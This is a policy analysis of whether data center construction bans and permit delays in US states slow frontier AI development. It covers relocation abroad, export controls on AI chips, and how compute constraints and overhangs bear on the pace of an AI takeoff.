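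Meta's Prometheus campus is in New Albany, Ohio, the state with the most ballot measures. Voters in nearby Granville and Pataskala approved bans on large data centers. Those bans could stop Meta or another company from expanding into either town, but they do not apply to New Albany.

Texas may have come closest to delaying a frontier developer. According to Focal News, regulators approved several permits soon after the halt, including a major one for SpaceX, another of Musk's companies. If that permit was for a site that will train frontier models, the halt delayed it by eight weeks at most.

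The biggest developers can also avoid the grid. Pacifico Energy obtained air permits before the freeze for GW Ranch, an 8,000-acre site in West Texas with 7.65 gigawatts of its own gas, solar and storage, as Energy Central's *Texas approves ‘largest permitted data center campus’ in the U.S* reports. The company aims to deliver power in the first half of 2027. A freeze on grid connections will do little to slow the site, whoever ends up using it.

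### An illustrative calculation

The rough calculation below shows how much the effect of a ban depends on the share of capacity that moves elsewhere. The numbers are illustrative and are not a forecast of any real ban's effect.

Suppose the world's AI companies start a year with 100 units of computing power and plan to triple it to 300 by adding 200 units. A state that would have hosted 5% of the additions, or 10 units, then bans new data centers for that year. If companies build none of those 10 units elsewhere, they finish the year with 290. If their computing power keeps tripling every year, they reach 300 about 11 days late. If they build nine of the 10 units elsewhere, they finish with 299 and reach 300 about 27 hours late.

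The general formula has two steps. Let g be the factor by which computing power grows in a year, s the share of the year's additions that the ban covers, and r the share of those that companies build elsewhere within the year. The loss L, as a fraction of what companies would have had at the end of the year, is

L = s(1 − r)(1 − 1/g)

and the delay in years is

ln(1/(1 − L)) / ln(g).

The factor (1 − 1/g) is there because a ban on new construction leaves existing computers running. The logarithms convert a missing fraction of computing power into the time steady growth takes to make it up.

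Texas might add roughly 5% of the world's new data center capacity for the year in four months, the length of its grid freeze. Leodex's *Texas ends data center subsidies, demands grid infrastructure funding* reports that Texas has 6.5 gigawatts under construction, about a fifth of the national total. If the United States accounts for three-quarters of the world's additions, about its share of advanced AI clusters in 2025, Texas accounts for 15% in a year and 5% in four months. A complete national freeze would cover 75% of the world's additions.

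The growth rate is uncertain too. The doubling every six months that the Institute for Progress reported would make g equal to 4. But that figure comes from 2024 and describes single training runs, and the world's total stock of AI chips may grow more slowly. Fortunately, the choice makes little difference:

| Ban lasting one year | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers 5% of additions, 90% built elsewhere | 32 hours | 27 hours | 24 hours |
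| Covers 5%, none built elsewhere | 13 days | 11 days | 10 days |
| Covers 15%, none built elsewhere | 41 days | 35 days | 31 days |
| Covers 75%, none built elsewhere | 8.1 months | 7.6 months | 7.2 months |

Raising r, the share of blocked projects that developers rebuild elsewhere, from zero to 90% cuts the delay to about a tenth, while doubling the growth rate from 2 to 4 changes it by about a quarter. The debate over local bans should therefore focus mostly on r, which nobody has measured.

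### Narayanan's five to ten hours

Narayanan's estimate for a one-year ban in one state, which Masley cites, is 5 to 10 hours, much less than the 11 days in the example above. It assumes that companies build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. Masley doesn't give the calculation, but the formula can show what inputs would produce this estimate.

With g = 3 and r = 0, a delay of 5 to 10 hours implies that the state would have hosted between 0.1% and 0.2% of the world's additions, which is very little for an average state. If the 50 states shared three-quarters of the world's additions equally, each would have 1.5%, and a one-year ban in one of them would cause a delay of a little over three days.

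The estimate makes more sense for a state like New York. According to Live in the Future, data centers and other very large users had asked for about 12 gigawatts of connections there by May 2026, compared with 474 gigawatts in Texas. If construction in the two states is proportional to these requests, New York would host about 0.4% of the world's new capacity, and a one-year ban there would delay frontier AI by about 20 hours. If only half of the lost computing power would have gone into developing better models, the delay would be about 10 hours.

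This is a guess at how someone could reach Narayanan's range, and it relies on two grid queues full of projects that may never be built. Still, it suggests that the estimate is reasonable for a state with few planned data centers and much too low for Texas, where the same formula gives about five weeks for a year-long ban.

### What could make the delay shorter or longer

Real moratoria mostly stop new applications and permits, whereas the formula assumes that a ban stops buildings from opening in the year it is in force. Brookings expects moratoria not to slow projects already under way. Since a gigawatt data center can take up to two years to build, a permit halt in 2026 would mainly affect the computing power available in 2028, and developers could use the wait to order equipment and finish their designs.

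For the same reason, a halt may delay a project by less time than the halt itself lasts. Live in the Future reports waits of 80 to 100 weeks for high-voltage transformers. If the Texas audit held up a developer for four months during a two-year wait for a transformer, the project may not open any later. BNEF's figure of 49.8 gigawatts is therefore a poor measure of the damage. It is more than seven times what Texas reportedly had under construction, and most of the projects it covers could be held up for a few months without opening any later.

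The length of the delay also depends on what companies build after the ban. In the example, they finished the year with 290 units instead of 300. If they then add the 600 units they had planned for the following year, they reach 890 instead of 900, and the delay shrinks from 11 days to less than four. If they also open the blocked buildings once the ban ends, the delay disappears. It stays at 11 days only if the loss slows later construction too, for example because companies have less revenue to invest.

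Limited chip supply could make the effect smaller still. If factories cannot make enough chips to fill the data centers companies want to open, a company blocked from opening one will install the same chips in another, leaving the total amount of computing unchanged. Local bans reduce that total only when powered buildings are scarcer than chips. The evidence that electricity is the slowest step suggests that this is often the case, though it can change from year to year.

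Companies also choose how to divide their computing power between training models and serving users. Anthropic expected serving users to take at least about as much power as frontier training. In the example, a company that lost its share of the missing 10 units could still train its next model on schedule by cutting the half that serves users by about 7%. A national freeze would be much harder to absorb this way, because it would leave companies with 150 units instead of 300. They could keep to their training plans only by turning away nearly all their customers, whose payments fund the chips.

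The formula also averages over all companies, while the frontier depends on whichever company is ahead. Blocking the leading developer's next campus would delay the frontier by at most the time the closest rival needs to catch up, and blocking one of the fourth-place company's campuses might not delay it at all.

Better algorithms would also shorten every delay in the table.

However, r should fall as bans spread. Developers can easily leave one state when the other 49 allow them to build, but each new moratorium leaves them fewer places to go. Suppose states that would have hosted 30% of the world's additions all banned construction for a year, and companies built only half of the lost capacity elsewhere. With g = 3, the delay would be about five weeks. Six separate bans of 5% each, with 90% of the lost capacity built elsewhere, would add up to a delay of less than one week. If the new governors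 of Texas and Georgia both impose the pauses they have called for, 2027 will be a better test than 2026 was of developers' ability to relocate.

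## Whether frontier AI would move to other countries

A developer who cannot find a willing American state can also look abroad. Supporters of fast permits, including Anthropic, fear that American delay would let autocracies gain frontier AI, either because companies would build in the Persian Gulf or because China would catch up. Delay makes a country less attractive to developers, but the countries best placed to gain from it are mostly democracies. Autocracies can't get enough advanced chips unless the American government allows it or fails to stop it.

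### One data center in ten countries

The best evidence on where developers would go is a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates what the same hypothetical 100-megawatt data center, using Nvidia's GB200 chips, would be worth in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country, it estimates the costs of construction, chips, power and taxes, the time until the chips start running, and the revenue. It then adds up twelve years of cash flows and a final value for the business, discounting money that arrives later.

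In the United States, such a data center is worth about $10 billion. Opening it a year late costs about $550 million, more than any other setback they tested:

| Change to the American data center | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

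Nearly all of the $543 million comes from the model discounting future income by about 6% a year. At that rate, delaying $10 billion of value by a year costs 1 − 1/1.06 of it, or about $566 million. Any business worth $10 billion would lose about as much by starting a year late. The calculation leaves out what an AI company probably fears most, that a rival with more computing power will train a better model and take its customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues discuss that danger but do not include it in their cash flows, so $550 million is likely an underestimate for a frontier company.

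Time to power is shortest in the UAE, at about 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. Most of the other countries take two to three years, but South Korea takes 40 months and Germany 42. The ranking by data center value is similar. The UAE is first, with a data center there worth about 3.5% more than one in the United States, which is second. Germany is last. The United States would rank first if its projects took nine months less, and fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, if they took a year longer.

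### Who overtakes the United States

The United States' fall from second to fifth does little to support the fear about autocracies, because the three countries that overtake it due to the delay are all democracies and the UAE was already ahead. The delay does make the UAE more attractive, since its advantage grows from 3.5% to between 9 and 10%, but a company that wanted to leave could also choose from several democracies.

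The model does not cover China, so the ranking can't show whether American delay would help China catch up. It also compares single projects and doesn't estimate how many a country could host. Finland uses roughly 80 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and one five-gigawatt cluster running constantly would use 44. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. If American construction stopped, other democracies could build some of the lost capacity, but much of it would go unbuilt for several years.

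A company would also do better to accept a delay in the United States if its customers would pay slightly more for computing there. In the model, 5% more revenue raises the data center's value by 8.5%, which more than makes up for opening a year late.

### What the model leaves out

A 100-megawatt data center is too small to train a frontier model today. According to the paper's notes, the largest AI data centers reached that size in mid-2024, and by March 2026 the largest that Epoch AI tracked was about one gigawatt. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the finances of a one-gigawatt site are similar, because most costs grow in proportion to the number of chips. That is reasonable for costs but less so for time, which matters most in their results. A grid that can supply 100 megawatts in two years may need much longer to supply a gigawatt. American projects are fast partly because they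 can generate power on site with gas turbines, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that this gets difficult at gigawatt scale.

The model counts time to power only from approval, so it leaves out most of the delay from zoning fights, environmental reviews and moratoria. Its American estimate also assumes a state like Texas rather than one like Massachusetts. The model can therefore be used to estimate the value of saving a year, but not how many years permitting reform would save. One industry operator told the researchers that finding energy delays developers more than permitting does, because they usually seek permits for several sites at once.

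The estimates for other countries are also less certain than the American one. The UAE estimate of 22 months depends largely on Stargate UAE, a site for OpenAI still under construction. Epoch AI expects the site's first phase, of 1.4 gigawatts, to be finished around January 2028, about two and a half years after work began. In Texas, OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts of its Abilene site running in 13 months. The two phases differ greatly in size, but they give little reason to think a frontier developer would save time by choosing Abu Dhabi over Abilene.

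### A larger share or a faster pace

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to gain ground relative to autocracies, but write that "the need is not for an overall acceleration in the AI buildout." They think a clear democratic lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. Someone who wants AI to advance slowly could agree with all of this, but the group's main proposal for democratic governments is to get data centers running sooner, which might speed up the whole industry.

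Suppose that in one year companies add 80 units of computing power in democracies and 20 in autocracies, and democracies want to raise their share of the additions from 80% to 85%. The table shows three ways to do it.

| Method | Added in democracies | Added in autocracies | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build more in democracies | 113 | 20 | 133 |
| Move construction to democracies | 85 | 15 | 100 |
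| Deny chips to autocracies | 80 | 14 | 94 |

Building more in democracies and denying chips to autocracies both achieve the goal, but the first raises the world's total by a third, while the second lowers it by 6%.

Faster permits could add construction or only move it, depending on whether electricity or chips are scarcer. The effect of local bans depends on the same thing. If chips are scarcer, a new data center in Ohio only takes them from somewhere else, perhaps Abu Dhabi. But Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has said that power is his company's biggest problem. Where power is scarcer, faster American permits would increase both the democracies' share of construction and its overall pace.

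Phillips-Robins and colleagues also suggest giving members of a democratic coalition preferential access to chips. This would steer data center construction toward democracies without increasing the total amount built, so it fits their stated goal better than permitting reform does.

### Singapore's pause

Singapore is the clearest case of data center construction moving to other countries. Its government stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when data centers used about 7% of the country's electricity, and began to allow a limited number again in 2022. Developers built in the nearby Malaysian state of Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam. Johor grew from a minor location into one of the region's main data center hubs. Nat Purser cites the episode as an argument against an American moratorium.

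Singapore's case shows that a national halt can send construction abroad within a few years. But Singapore is smaller than New York City, and companies can serve customers there almost as well from neighboring Johor. American developers have no similar alternative nearby except perhaps Canada, which is a democracy and an ally. The data centers that moved were also mostly for ordinary computing. Frontier training could in principle move farther, but it needs far more power and far more of the chips whose export the US government restricts.

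The move to Malaysia and Indonesia made oversight harder. Chinese companies rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centers that held American chips the companies could not buy themselves, and the United States now treats Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore as places from which chips might reach China. Construction that moves to a friendly neighbor can therefore still help a rival.

### The Gulf after the war

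Before 2026, the Gulf looked like the obvious destination for American companies frustrated by delays at home. A government that owns the utilities can order them to connect a data center first, without having to win over a county board. The war between the United States and Iran has made the region much less attractive. NYU Stern's *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March. In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened technology sites in the region in a video that showed Stargate UAE.

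Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. They also tested how the war might affect the UAE's ranking. If it delays construction by six months, raises construction costs other than computing equipment by 10%, and adds insurance costing 0.5% of the investment each year, a data center in the UAE is worth 1.7% less than an American one. With a one-year delay and twice those cost increases, the UAE falls to sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States. They warn that good data on the war's effects is scarce, so these figures are only a rough guide.

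Even in peacetime, the Gulf could not replace the United States as a host for AI data centers. The region generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States. Epoch AI expects AI data centers worldwide to need more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. Used constantly, 100 gigawatts comes to nearly 880 terawatt-hours a year, more than the Gulf generated in 2023. The Gulf could still host a few very large training sites, and someone worried about who controls the most powerful models might reasonably object to even one.

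The US government can prevent frontier AI development from moving to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, because exporters need an American license to send advanced chips there. A frontier training site in either country would therefore require American approval.

### China has electricity but lacks chips

China has ample electricity but makes few AI chips. It generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that it has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. They put its production of AI chips at 1 to 4% of American production in 2025 and expect 1 to 2% in 2026, despite more than $150 billion in government support for the industry since 2014. In 2025, China had 14% of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, and the United States had three-quarters.

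A rough calculation shows how much the chip shortage matters. Suppose the United States has 75 of the world's 100 units of computing power and China has 14, and that chip factories make enough to add 200 units in a year. If China made 4% as many chips as everyone else, it could add about eight units from its own factories. Even if the United States built nothing that year, China would finish with about 22 units to America's 75.

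The greater danger in this example comes from the 150 units of chips that American data centers would have installed. Nvidia and its competitors would look for other buyers, and if many of the chips went to China, a one-year freeze could wipe out the American lead. A long national halt is therefore much safer with strict export controls, which is one reason the Sanders moratorium bill included an export ban.

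State and local bans are too small to give China the lead in AI. If most of the blocked projects move to another state, as critics of these bans usually argue, a one-year ban covering 5% of the world's new data center capacity delays AI companies by about a day. Critics can't consistently claim both that local bans are futile and that they help China take the lead, unless they expect the bans to spread across most of the country.

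### The November rule on renting chips

For years, American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but did not clearly stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips over the internet, as IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud rental a "path of least resistance" for companies that could not buy the chips. In August 2026, a U.S. agency was studying how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the concern to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

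The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, responded with a rule that took effect on November 19. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will give more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau, or other countries under an American arms embargo.

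The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, less than 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the limit applies to linked data centers together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a Chinese customer's work across them. A data center that already served such customers has 90 days to get a license.

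The rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. An American company that gives up on building in Virginia can therefore still build in Johor, Malaysia, but it will have trouble renting much of the site to a Chinese AI developer. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that the US government may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

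People who value delay can use these points to answer Anthropic and the Institute for Progress. The United States leads because American companies design the best chips, allied countries make them, and Washington can decide who receives them. If export controls work, the country could build data centers more slowly for a year or two and still keep most of its lead. If they fail, building faster at home would not stop a Chinese company from buying or renting the chips.

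### How export controls erode

One counter-reply is that the controls have already failed to stop many chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. In one place, that would be three-quarters of the power that Anthropic expected a frontier training run to need in 2027, although smuggled chips are probably scattered among many sites.

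Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, support SemiAnalysis's estimate with trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China is therefore an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's. China's figure for server trade from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's own. Much of this trade could be ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged about $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary ones. This is strong evidence of large-scale diversion, though it can't establish the exact amount. SemiAnalysis also benefits from attention to the subject, because it sells detailed data on it.

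Washington has also loosened the controls itself. Until January 2026, officials presumed they would refuse licenses to sell China the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters must show that the computing power they send will not exceed half of what goes to American customers. Slower American construction would lower that ceiling, since American customers would buy fewer chips. But half is a lot for China, whose own factories make only a few percent as many AI chips as American companies do.

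Building data centers in the United States is not enough to keep computing power out of China's hands. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may legally build a data center on American soil and use it from abroad. The American government could at least inspect such a site or shut it down, but it would need to know who was using the chips, and it would probably need a new law. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give it clearer authority over rented computing.

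Enforcement can still work quickly when the government is serious about it. After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks paused related loans. These reactions suggest that the industry expects the rule to matter, although officials could soften it by granting licenses.

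The erosion of export controls is a better reason to enforce them than to build data centers faster. Faster construction would reduce smuggling only if American buyers outbid smugglers for a limited supply of chips, and the government can address smuggling more directly by tracking chips and prosecuting dealers. Chinese manufacturing is a harder problem because enforcing the controls better won't stop Chinese factories from improving. If those factories are likely to catch up in five years or so, people will disagree about whether the United States should use that time to build as much as possible or to negotiate limits while it still has the advantage.

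### If the American government is the worry

The argument so far assumes that the world is safer if the United States leads. Phillips-Robins and colleagues defend the general idea by pointing to Chernobyl, where secrecy and reluctance to report bad news helped cause the disaster. They fear that the same habits would make an authoritarian AI project more dangerous. They add in a note that democracies have such failures too, but are better on average at airing dissent and correcting mistakes.

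Some safety advocates trust the current American government much less. They may think it will refuse to regulate AI companies, or will use powerful AI to watch its citizens and punish opponents. They read the Carnegie ranking differently, because a delay that sends data centers to Canada or Finland would put some of the computing power under governments they trust more. Those governments could inspect the sites and set conditions for using them. The paper suggests that even a single-digit share of the world's computing power gives a country some leverage, if that country can credibly threaten to switch it off.

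That leverage has limits, since American companies would own many of the data centers and would still have to follow American law. The host would also depend on the United States for new chips. Export controls increase this dependence, because the United States could use them to deny chips to Canada as well as China. Relying on the controls to make an American slowdown safe therefore means trusting the officials who run them, who loosened the rules on China in January and tightened them in November.

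The less difference someone sees between the American and Chinese governments, the less reason they have to take risks to keep the United States ahead in AI. Someone who thinks American leadership would be far safer might accept somewhat faster development for a slightly better chance of keeping the lead. People who distrust both governments, because they expect either one to misuse the technology, have more reason to want slower development everywhere or a treaty that binds both countries.

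Their judgment should not depend too much on who is president now. In the model, American data centers take an average of 24 months to start running after approval. At that pace, one approved in December 2026 will start running in December 2028, a month after the next presidential election, and may operate for another twelve years.

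## Whether slower construction makes an AI takeoff safer

By the time a data center approved today opens, AI may be doing much of the work of improving AI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, partly with AI's help. A takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement, so that capabilities rise much faster than before. Safety advocates fear it because people would have little time to find one system's faults before companies replaced it with a more powerful one.

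Slower construction could make an AI takeoff more gradual by keeping chips scarce. It could also make the takeoff more abrupt if better methods and unspent money accumulate during the delay and companies then use them all at once.

### Three feedback loops

AI could speed up its own progress through software, through chip design or through construction.

In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms or training data. A company uses them to train a stronger model on the chips it already has, and the stronger model does the next round of research. Each round requires no new construction and takes as long as the experiments and the training run, perhaps a few months.

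In the chip-design loop, AI designs chips that do more calculations for the same electricity, and those chips run more AI. Each round of the loop takes a year or more because a factory has to make the new chips. A company can install them in an existing building in place of old ones, so zoning boards and waits for grid connections have little effect on this loop. A law that banned upgrades to existing data centers could stop it.

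In the construction loop, the money AI earns, and eventually the robots it controls, go toward building the chip factories, power plants and data centers needed to run more AI. Each round of this loop takes years, and friction has most of its effect here.

A takeoff that started with software would begin in existing data centers, where no county board could stop it. Earlier permit delays would still affect it indirectly, because they would have left companies with fewer chips when it began. How much that matters depends on how heavily AI research relies on chips.

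### How much AI research depends on chips

If AI could do the thinking of a thousand extra researchers, a company would have many more ideas to test. But the company tests ideas by running experiments on chips, and it would have no more chips than before.

Economists describe this kind of problem with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let K be the computing power available for research and L the amount of skilled thinking, by people or AI, and set both to 1 at the start. If the two are equally important, one standard formula for research output is

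R = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = √(KL). The table shows what happens if AI multiplies the thinking by 100 while the number of chips stays the same.

| σ | Research output |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | No change |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much |
| 2 | 30 times as much |

If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power (σ) is 0.5, even unlimited thinking could at most double output. If σ is 2, a takeoff could go a long way on existing chips.

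Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on research computing and wages to make the first estimate for frontier AI research of σ, a measure of how easily labor can replace chips. They got opposite results from two models. In the basic model, chips and labor are strong substitutes, so AI research could accelerate without more chips. The second model accounts for frontier experiments getting larger as AI models grow. In that model, σ is about zero, so extra labor achieves almost nothing unless the supply of chips grows too.

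The two models differ on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a method that works on a small model reliably works on a large one, a company can test thousands of ideas with little compute. If some methods show their value only at full size, each test of those methods uses a large part of a data center. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are limited. The data also come from a period when people did most of the thinking, so they are a weak guide to a company that can do a hundred times as much.

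*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) divides the problem further by treating experiments, running AI systems as researchers, and training the next model as separate uses of computing power. Too little computing power for any of these could hold back progress, as could a shortage of data or human labor. Because the AI researchers run on chips, slower construction would reduce their number whatever σ is, but σ determines whether better software could make up for the loss.

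*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways that better AI helps research. A company can get more AI work out of each chip, or AI can take over tasks that only people could do before. Because the tasks complement each other, those that still need people limit the gains from automating the others. The model also accounts for duplicated effort. If its parameter for this is 0.5, four times as much research yields twice the progress. But the model leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, so it can't show whether slower construction would prevent a takeoff.

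People who value delay should hope that σ is close to zero, because a shortage of chips would then restrain even the software loop. If σ is well above one, slower construction might postpone the start of a takeoff but would do little to slow it once under way.

### How fast AI was improving in 2026

In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published some of the best evidence on the pace of progress, OpenAI's record of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The record uses log-perplexity, also called loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next.

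*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzes the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested the models on code from its own systems that it had kept out of their training. The paper reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means that the probability a typical model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterward.

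This looks like what a software loop would produce, but there are other explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. In gw's account, when OpenAI solved the problem, it applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computing power it had not been using. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives this account some support by noting that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He doubts that the shape of the curve is a measurement error, but says it could be, since the test data are few and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces.

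Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. METR researchers suggested in December that this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica notes that they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for its successes.

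Growth in Epoch AI's index sped up earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason at length. On LessWrong, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that Anthropic got the same speedup from reasoning training in late 2025, more than a year after OpenAI. If so, neither speedup is good evidence that AI was accelerating its own development.

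There is also direct evidence about AI's contribution to research. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that coding agents plausibly make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, since the company reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. But METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) examined the public record of algorithmic improvements on seven problems, such as training a small language model quickly, and found no clear acceleration, although discoveries of mathematical results and security flaws had sped up. A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain the difference, because some of the seven problems need very few chips.

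The most useful missing fact in the dispute over construction is how much computing power OpenAI used for each model. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with computing power on the horizontal axis. If the steep fall in 2026 came mostly from larger training runs, slower construction in earlier years would have prevented some of it. But OpenAI could have made much of the same progress with fewer data centers if better methods were the main cause.

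### Improvements that need no new data centers

Companies keep improving their training methods, so each year they need less computing power to train a model of the same quality. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post revised in February 2026, collects three similar estimates, which put the amount needed at a quarter to a third of the previous year's.

Better data may account for most of this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of the public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training techniques made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, or a little less than twice as efficient each year. This is slower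 than the other estimates, but Patel and Han's largest runs used a millionth of the computing power at which Sanders's September bill would apply, and some methods may help large models more than small ones. Cleaning up a dataset doesn't require a permit, so much of this work could continue through a construction halt.

A halt to construction restricts how much computing power companies can use to train a model and to answer each question. But some supporters of moratoria also concede that people can get more out of a finished model by giving it better tools, better instructions and software that checks its work. For example, if a model succeeds at half of its tasks and a program can reliably detect failures, retrying each failed task once raises the success rate to 75% with only 50% more attempts. These supporters expect such methods to make a fixed model perhaps two or three times as useful,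 not ten times. Companies also need computing power to test the methods, so a halt would slow this work somewhat.

A moratorium on data center construction might leave too much of the problem untouched for someone mainly worried about job losses. For those worried about a takeoff, the danger is that companies could turn their current models into excellent AI researchers. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that further training of existing base models would be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, the software loop could start even if no more data centers were built.

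### The dispute over overhangs

Opponents of delay fear that a construction halt would create a compute overhang, a stock of unused chips or methods. Leicht thinks the world has so far avoided one. Supporters of delay reply that scarce chips keep each step in AI progress small.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, say that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. If companies agree not to train better models, they accumulate methods they aren't using. If they move chips from research to serving customers, they can move them back. If they delay a release, they hold a more capable model than the public knows about. A construction halt leaves few chips idle, but methods still improve during the halt, and investors may save their money until it ends.

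A simple example shows when each side is right. It measures a model by its effective computing power, which is the computing power available for training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Computing power and efficiency both start at 1 and triple every year. The table compares restrictions that last for the first year, ignoring the time training takes.

| First year | Best model after 1 year | After 2 years | Growth in second year |
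|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 9 | 81 | 9-fold |
| Construction stops, then resumes at its old pace | 3 | 27 | 9-fold |
| Construction stops, then catches up completely | 3 | 81 | 27-fold |
| Training of better models stops, construction continues | 1 | 81 | 81-fold |
| Both stop, then construction resumes at its old pace | 1 | 27 | 27-fold |

If construction resumes at its old pace, capability never jumps or grows faster than it would have without the halt. Each later level of capability arrives six months late. This delay is half as long as the halt because methods keep improving while construction is stopped. If researchers also need new chips to improve their methods, and efficiency therefore rises by a factor of only 1.7 during the halt, the delay is nine months.

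Companies would also begin a takeoff with fewer chips. Suppose a takeoff starts when the best model reaches 81. Without a restriction, companies get there after 24 months with nine times their original computing power. After a construction halt, they get there after 30 months with 5.2 times as much, because better methods account for more of the progress. They would then have 42% fewer chips for experiments and AI researchers, which would help a lot if σ is close to zero.

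If construction catches up completely, the opponents of delay have a point. The best model reaches level 9 four months late but reaches level 81 on the original date. People have eight months between those levels instead of twelve, so the halt has moved four months from the later stage to the earlier one. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang is harmful on balance only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the extra time beforehand. Here the total time is the same, but the halt would do slight harm because the later months are probably worth more, since researchers could spend them studying models closer to the dangerous ones. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) adds that a society may cope badly with progress that has built up before it could adapt.

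But catching up completely would be difficult. Computing power would have to grow ninefold in the second year, which would require enough chips, transformers and electricians. Chip makers that sold less during the halt would have had less reason to expand. Ordinary local delays are even less likely to cause a jump because they end at different times. One county's lawsuit might end in March and another's grid study a year later. The riskiest kind of delay is a national moratorium with a fixed end date, because every company could order equipment and prepare sites in time for that date.

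The sharpest jump in the table comes from stopping training while construction continues. If gw is right, OpenAI did something similar by accident when its pretraining stalled for two years and then improved steeply. That supports the worry about overhangs, but it is a stronger argument against pausing training alone than against slowing construction. Slowing construction during a pause makes the later jump smaller, as the last row shows.

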